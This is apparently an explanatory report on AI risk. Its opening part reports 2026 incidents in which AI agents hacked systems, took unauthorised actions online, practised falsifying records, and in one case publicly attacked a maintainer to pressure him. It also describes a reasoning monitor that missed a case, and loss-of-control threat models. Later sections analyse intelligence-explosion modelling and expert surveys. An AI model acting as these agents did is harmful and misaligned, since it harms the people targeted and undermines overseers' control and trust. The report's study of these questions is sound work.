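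Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading too much into what a model writes. Anthropic had made that mistake in a model's favour in July, when it accepted the model's statements that it believed it was in a simulation.

ABC News reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, in which a model found ways around another company's security. That month the UK AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

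### Do the missing guardrails explain it?

Some observers replied, correctly, that people had switched off guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Both companies removed filters they normally put around a released model to measure what the model could do. In its *Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI maintains that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found that one of its standard sets of filters would have blocked the three cases it studied closely.

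That explains why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they tried. The Claude models still had their safety training, and as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, neither OpenAI model was a version built to obey every request. The tests themselves are a better explanation, since all these agents had been told to hack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But Lynch and colleagues mention a real case that involved no hacking exercise. A volunteer who maintains a software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

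Guardrails can also fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent such incidents as agents improve.

### Newer models and the risk of losing control

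Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, but its later models did better in a replica of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result may be a poor guide to how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, the independent testing group where Wijk and Cotra work, investigate the four incidents. METR will have access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can agree to extend.

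In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no immediate risk of a loss of control. According to Axios, AI systems would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown. Five months later, agents at OpenAI kept up a joint project for days, broke into real systems and practised falsifying their records. Wijk and colleagues describe no resistance to shutdown when a large share of the agents stopped at once on 12 July, and some of the remaining agents simply waited after their stolen passwords stopped working. The February judgement could still be right, but by a smaller margin. Companies are also working on some of the missing abilities, such as long-term planning, because customers want agents that have them.

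### What to expect of stronger models

The incidents look most like agents recklessly pursuing assigned tasks. If that is the main fault, stronger models will cause trouble wherever a task is impossible or cheating would raise a score, and developers can reduce that trouble by fixing the tasks and rewarding agents that report failure. The remaining failures would do more damage. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite the Hugging Face attack and suggest that more capable agents might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to contain.

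If incoherence is the main fault, longer tasks will bring more accidents, but a single agent would seldom stick to a harmful plan long enough to gain much power. A large group of agents might be more consistent than its members. In July, individual agents crashed, ran out of time or got in each other's way, and the project continued because others took over the work.

People who blame misbehaviour on the staging and the missing guardrails should expect stronger models to behave well in ordinary use, and misbehaviour to become rarer as companies build better tests. Others think that models are acquiring ends of their own, which Opus 4's blackmail and the false labels suggest more than the incidents do. They should also expect less misbehaviour in tests, because stronger models will be better at recognising tests. A falling rate would therefore favour neither view. Experiments like the one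 on Sonnet 4.5 are more useful, because they change what the model represents about its situation and do not depend on testers fooling it.

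## Would human level soon be followed by something far beyond it?

Many of the warnings assume that AI would not stay at human level for long, because a machine as capable as the people who built it could take over the work of improving AI.

I. J. Good, who worked with Turing on German codes during the war, gave this argument its classic form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good wrote that there would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would be left far behind (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

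Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because the advice on controlling the machine would come from the machine itself. If it was not docile, it could give bad advice, and people, being much less intelligent, might not notice. Companies that plan to use AI to oversee more capable AI face a similar problem.

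The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some scale designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, and each gain is half the one before. Every machine builds a better one, but none reaches 120. An explosion needs gains that arrive quickly and do not shrink too fast, and researchers have begun to estimate whether AI research would produce such gains.

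### A workforce that enlarges itself

Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, concentrate on software, meaning the data, algorithms and code that go into AI. A company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips need factories. In their model, AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again.

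The workforce of AI researchers could become very large. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That capacity is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, which may be optimistic.

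Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on a number called the returns to research effort, or r. In its simplest form the relation is:

A = Sʳ

S is the total research effort so far, and A is the quality of the software, measured, for example, by how much AI work a fixed stock of computers can do. If r is 1.5, doubling S multiplies A by 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling A also doubles the workforce. Each new doubling of A requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, but twice as many researchers are working on it. It therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, the months needed are:

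| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 4.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Third | 5.7 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Tenth | 19 | 4 | 0.5 |
| All ten together | 98 | 40 | 17 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. They take more than eight years if r is 0.8 and less than a year and a half if r is 1.5.

Chan and colleagues use a slightly fuller equation that separates two effects the simple one combines. In it, λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r, defined as λ/β, is above 1 and slows if it is below. The same threshold applies to the simple formula, which is the special case in which λ equals 1.

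The values come from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central figures between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

The figure for λ looks wrong. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, although Chan and colleagues themselves say that researchers duplicate each other's work, and Ord gives 1 as the upper limit in the standard economic model. This is probably because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate includes gains that came from chips. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r at the same average of about 1.39 would delay the tenfold acceleration only from 17 months to about 23.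 Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the same confusion may also have inflated r, which would be a more serious problem.

The uncertainty is large even without this problem. The 90 percent intervals for r extend below 1 in two of the three areas, one as low as 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting people who had published papers in an area, which is a rough guide to work that happens mostly inside companies. Most estimates also ignore improvements in the later stages of training, which may make them too low. The evidence makes an explosion plausible but is too weak to make it the default expectation.

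The far end of the calculation should not be taken literally either. With r at 1.5, an infinite series of doublings would finish in just over 19 months, leaving infinitely good software. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time, the time from one AI system to its improved successor, shrinks to zero. If that time has a minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential for a while, but it never becomes infinitely fast.

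He also points out that models of this kind usually measure efficiency, so they predict an explosion in the amount of labour. He treats this as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But many average researchers may never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would, so the claim that more labour would lead to superintelligence still needs an argument.

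### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues discuss four kinds of friction. One is diminishing returns: many fields, from computer hardware to drug development, have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. r already includes this effect, but the other three frictions could stop an explosion even if r is well above 1.

AI researchers need computing power for experiments, so if AI produces a hundred times as many ideas and the number of chips stays the same, most ideas will have to wait to be tested. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. If small experiments reliably predict results at full size, as scaling laws sometimes allow, a company can test far more ideas on the same chips. Training data could also run short. The supply of text on the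 internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can make up for this in mathematics and programming by practising on problems with checkable answers, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.

Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and by Amdahl's law they would limit how much AI could speed up research as a whole. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, at most a hundred times. If Klainerman is right that major advances in AI will continue to need new ideas from people, coming up with those ideas is one such task. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automation can still overcome these bottlenecks if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware, but they know of no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

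Finally, some processes take time however many researchers work on them. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more. By the tenth doubling in the r = 1.5 column, software would have to double six times during one such run, so each new model would need to be 64 times better than the last. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model after pretraining or by making training more efficient, but it is unknown how much this would help.

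### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. This overstates AI's part in the research, since someone also has to decide what the code should test. A better figure is the share of research and development work that AI "leads", which rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. AI is at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

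These shares do not translate directly into speed. If the 26 percent took no time and everything else stayed the same, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the tasks that people still lead.

The best outside estimate of the speed comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

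The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

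METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone then makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. He argues that a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, so some of the gain comes from the chips. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used for experiments. If he is right, the loop depends on a steady supply of new chips and could not run on software alone.

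Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she also judges that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing dated 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current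 ones.

Her calculation depends on the speed-up compounding. A twofold speed-up is to be expected at this stage whether r is 0.8 or 1.5, because adding millions of hours of AI labour makes research faster in either case. If r is 0.8, the effect would later wear off.

Earlier changes of pace also had more ordinary causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that an earlier acceleration began at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, and that one of its four measures showed no acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) similarly explains the recent rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss by suggesting that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that two years of accumulated improvements took effect together when it solved the problem. This explanation fits the timing well, and it would mean that the rapid fall is a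 poor guide to what comes next.

### The papers that were not good enough

Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks that software can score, such as making a small model train faster. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a researcher's whole job. In a "shadow evaluation", an agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

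They ran the test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors then scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half the money unspent, and neither kept to the length limit.

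The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who already expected AI to be a normal technology, so the result fits their views. These biases matter less than they would in a close case, because the agents' own reviewers had found many of the same faults. A second agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. But two papers are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since.

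An earlier AI system got a paper through peer review at a workshop, which seems to suggest the opposite, but this is weaker evidence because its developers had submitted three papers and reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The rejections and METR's estimate are compatible, since METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers. The disagreement is about what kind of work AI research mostly needs. If it needs good judgement about which questions to ask and when to start again, the agents failed at a part of the work that is hard to automate. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that past gains in the efficiency of AI methods came largely from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. Agents that are good at small, measurable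 improvements could therefore speed up much of the work even if they can't write a decent paper.

### Ways past human level without an explosion

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call a system superintelligent only if it is more intelligent and capable than a large organisation of people. They describe four routes to superintelligence from human-level AI: using more computing power, finding a fundamentally new method, combining many AI systems into a collective, and having AI improve itself. Several could happen at once, and only self-improvement needs the loop that r describes.

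Their figures for computing power show how much could happen without it. Over the past decade, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on AI hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about three. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about eleven each year, which they round down to ten. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. That would be enough to run ten billion copies of today's AI systems for every copy running now, which is more copies than there are people.

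More copies of a system may not make the group as a whole more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues also leave open how much ability the extra computing power would add. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much computing power as the last, exponential growth in computing power brings only steady progress. Growth that looks exponential also tends to level off when something runs short, following an S-shaped curve, and they think present methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade. New methods might then restart progress, but nobody can predict when they will be found.

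Progress is unlikely to stop at human level. Chess programs passed the best players in the 1990s and kept improving, since nothing about the game made human skill a limit. A system that only imitated human writing might level off near the people it imitated, but models also learn from problems whose answers software can check. If each round of AI improving AI brought a smaller gain than the last, AI could still pass human level in other ways. Society would then probably have years to adjust, rather than the months it might have if the gains kept growing.

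### The measurement that would decide it

The most useful thing to know is whether software keeps improving faster as AI takes over the research, without extra computing power. A company could test this by recording, every few months, how much computation its newest methods need to train a model to a fixed level of ability. At present the amount halves about every 4.5 months. If the next halvings took 3.4 and 2.6 months while the computing power for experiments stayed the same, r would be above 1 and the frictions would not yet have stopped the loop. If halvings took longer and longer even with AI doing nearly all the work, that would be strong evidence against an explosion.

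No leading company keeps its computing power constant, so someone would have to correct for the growth. That would require figures on how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI models as researchers, which could come from the standard reports on AI research that Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring. It would be cleaner to give one research group a fixed number of chips for two years and let it use every new model as a researcher. Repeating the shadow evaluations with each generation of models would show whether agents were also getting better at the kind of judgement that efficiency figures don't measure.

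The result might come late. Halving the computing power needed for the same work three times, in 4.5, 3.4 and then 2.6 months, takes ten and a half months in total, and by then the same chips could do eight times as much.

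## How much weight do researchers' warnings deserve?

Governments and companies may have to act before anyone can measure whether AI progress is accelerating out of control, so their decisions will depend heavily on what researchers expect. Expert opinion is most reliable in fields where people make the same kind of judgement many times and learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. AI researchers know a lot about present systems, but none of them has seen a superintelligence or an AI catastrophe.

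### What the surveys found

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. The team asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a smaller survey in 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved by only one year.

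Of the researchers surveyed, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

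O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, seem to have found something quite different. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. Only about 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent other misuse, 9 percent misinformation and 7 percent jobs. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

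The two results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and considers a flood of misinformation certain could easily name misinformation. The 3 percent for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" were separate categories. Adding those to existential risk gives at most about 10 percent, roughly the share for malicious use. But fear of how people use AI is still more common, accounting for nearly a quarter of the answers.

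In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2025, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a judgement about one route to AGI, though people often quote it against the warnings. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. It's hard to say whether the 76 percent have been right so far, because developers have changed their methods a good deal and nobody specified how much change would make an approach a new one.

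The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The lower figure is becoming less relevant because the agents of late 2026 already do more than assist in mathematics and software, though robots are still far from matching the best humans at physical work.

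Groups that gathered because of the subject gave much higher figures. Fifty-nine attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent in February, before they met, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave even higher figures, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
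|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, if progress is slow | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| The same experts, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| Attendees of the summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
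| The Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same as the AI researchers | About 50% |

### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues also asked some of their respondents when machines would be able to do every *job* better and more cheaply than people, and the answers gave an even chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the team does not know why this date is almost seventy years later than the one for tasks. Before answering the question about jobs, respondents had to consider particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought obstacles to mind.

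The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task, and the rest gave the chance for particular years. The first group's answers put such machines 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the shift is still real because both surveys used both forms.

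Asking experts about many dangers separately can raise the total risk that their answers imply. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged that 18 of them each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if things went on as usual. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be over 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the ratings imply a lower figure. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance to a much easier threshold, an AI-driven event by 2031 that kills fifty people or does $100 billion of damage.

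People can also misreport the answers. The institute once asked its panel what share of fellow panellists would eventually say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as the probability of the scenario. But a panellist who is sure that progress will be ambiguous, and that a fifth of the panel will call it rapid, gives nearly the same answer as one who sees a one-in-five chance of progress so fast that everybody will call it rapid. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its wording after a critic pointed this out.

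Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer" point of view, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. He said almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

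Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its design in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group she works for. The team asked about extinction in several ways, and the median answer was 5 or 10 percent each time. Half of the respondents had to consider everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. She could add that the question with the 5 percent median asks about "future AI advances" without telling respondents to assume human-level AI.

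This answers the charge that one loaded question produced the result, but not Dietterich's complaint that few respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. It also doesn't remove the effect of mentioning extinction at all, which O'Donovan and colleagues avoided by asking an open-ended question. Their question shows what researchers think about unprompted. A government planning for disasters also needs to know what researchers say when asked to consider the worst case, which Grace's question shows.

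### Who answers

The Harvard audience answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers, and their median was ten times as high. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Most of the summit's attendees had chosen it as a career, so high estimates from them are to be expected. Neither figure was given dishonestly, but neither represents what informed people in general believe.

The same effect could distort the 2023 survey, in which only 15 percent of the people contacted took part. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Only a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of very intelligent machines. Those who had thought little or very little about such machines gave the same median risk as everyone else,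 5 percent.

That last fact is good evidence that worried people did not dominate the survey. It also weakens the case for treating the 5 percent figure as expert judgment, because people who could hardly remember thinking about the question gave the same answer as those who had studied it.

If every researcher who ignored the survey invitation had answered zero, some 1,300 people, about one in fifteen of those invited, would still have put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 percent or more. So the concern extends beyond a handful of eccentrics, even if the median for the whole field is well below 5 percent.

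The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is no better in this respect, since its response rate was lower, at 7.6 percent by their own calculation. Margaret Mitchell, of the company Hugging Face, criticized the 2023 survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose participants might have had other priorities. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had.

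Interviews give more detail than surveys but usually cover even narrower groups. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The team found some of the 25 by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and others through personal contacts, so the result is weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. The interviews are more informative about differences within the group. Researchers at universities doubted explosive growth more than those at the leading companies did.

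Company researchers may know more than academics, since they see unreleased models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge suggests another reason for the split in opinion in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*: people who expect a lot from present methods are more likely to take jobs at companies that pursue them. That would produce the split even if nobody learned anything from the job. Tracking researchers' views before and after they changed employers would show which explanation matters more.

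By late 2026 the concern had spread. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier models. This fits the statements researchers had signed that year, but the majority includes both people who would accept a delay of a few weeks and people who want a treaty. Wording made a large difference in polls of the American public, and it probably affects researchers' answers too.

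### The record of past forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 computers still could not reliably recognise a cup. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were made. The experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those of earlier predictions that had failed.

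This record is a good reason to distrust any particular date, but it does not show that later forecasts will err in the same direction. Several recent ones have erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating AI's progress. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks in 2023, and their respondents thought it would take more than ten years before AI had an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. Three years later Levent Alpöge proved that hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's models, as Scott Aaronson reported in November 2026. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a 9 percent chance, and superforecasters 2 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

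Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, commented that in her decade of working on AI, the speed of progress had surprised her "again and again", however often she revised her predictions. A good forecaster should be surprised in both directions, so someone who is always surprised in the same direction is still revising too little.

But not every forecast has been too slow. In 2023, respondents gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues had repeated from their 2016 survey. They also gave later dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but an earlier date for automating AI researchers. Researchers in 2016 seem to have expected too much from machines in the physical world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more accurate forecasts. Half of the forecasters in that survey expected machines to reach human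 level by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts for 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly right. That is only one year of test scores, but it is evidence against the idea that people who fear AI must be exaggerating its progress.

Estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the signal, but it probably does so less than it appears to, because survey respondents, traders and modelers all read the same news. Sarma and colleagues also note that no AGI forecasts have been resolved yet, so there are none to check anyone's accuracy against. Someone who is excellent at predicting what AI will be able to do may also be poor at predicting how it will affect us, so a good record of forecasting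 AI's results in mathematics contests supports their AGI dates much more than their estimate of the risk.

### Do the warnings serve the people who give them?

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks companies warn of danger partly because they have made large investments that "have to pay off". He told Barfield that their message amounts to "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". Such a warning also advertises the product, since only a very powerful system could be so dangerous.

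A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that suit it. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting it. Large companies can easily afford tests, audits and licences, but a new competitor may not be able to. An equal slowdown would also keep whoever is ahead in the lead, and critics abroad suspect a national motive. When American chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China described it as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

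These motives are plausible, so companies' proposals deserve close scrutiny. A rule that imposes the same paperwork on every firm, whatever its size, would support the charge of regulatory capture. A limit on how fast the most advanced models may improve is harder to explain as capture, because it would restrict the leading companies first and let others catch up. Amodei's plan includes both kinds of measure.

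Marketing is a poor explanation for the warnings in general. Turing and Wiener had no AI company. Hinton left Google before he spoke freely. Coxon gave up his job to say that both of his employers had been irresponsible. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is unlikely to promote the company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

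People who stay at a company while warning about it give up less than people who leave. They may hold shares, and their work may speed up what they fear. That can look like hypocrisy, though many believe a less careful competitor would take their place. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone holds this belief sincerely or because it is convenient.

The critics and the safety organisations have interests as well, so discounting every interested party would leave almost nobody to listen to. LeCun made his accusation while working for Meta, which gave its models away and stood to lose from licensing. He now runs a company based on the idea that language models are a dead end. Safety organisations raise money from donors who fear AI, and Scientific American notes that some of these donors have funded AI Impacts. Grace answers that such funding is easy to get without pleasing anyone, and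 that much of it goes to paying respondents to make the sample less biased.

A sacrifice shows that a person is sincere, but the person may still be wrong. It helps to separate what insiders have seen from what they predict. When Coxon says that two companies are racing, or Hubinger that a plan is missing, they describe workplaces they know, and outside evaluators could check what they say. These statements deserve a lot of weight, particularly because they go against the speaker's employer. When the same people say that AI may kill everyone within ten years, they rely on arguments about power-seeking and self-improvement that anyone can examine, and their jobs give them only a modest advantage in judging those arguments.

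### What a p(doom) can tell a reader

A p(doom) expresses how strongly one person believes something about an event that has never happened and can happen only once. It can't be tested the way a weather forecaster's 70 percent chance of rain can, by collecting a few hundred such forecasts and counting how often it rained. Nor is it based on records like those of pump and valve failures, which engineers can use to estimate the chance of an accident at a nuclear power station.

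Experience will also be slow to correct a mistaken estimate. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control very soon, which Christiano put at 4 percent for the following year. Suppose a reader thinks his figure and a sceptic's 0.1 percent are equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a catastrophe, the probability that Christiano's figure is right falls only from 50 to 49 percent, because that outcome is almost as likely under his estimate as under the sceptic's.

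A number is still more informative than a phrase like "meaningful risk", which could stand for 1 percent or 40 percent. With a figure, people can see how much they disagree and notice when someone's estimate changes. Some researchers who say 5 percent may mean something far smaller, since few people are used to thinking about small probabilities. That is harder to believe of the respondents in Grace and colleagues' survey who gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. They made up 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question.

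AI Impacts argues that the public would have good reason to relax if nobody who worked on AI were worried. The surveys show that some of them are. They do not establish that the risk is 5 percent, but a danger can justify research and precautions without having a precise probability. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by the team behind the open-question survey, says that researchers' opinions show how the people who steer the technology see its risks, but are not useful as predictions.

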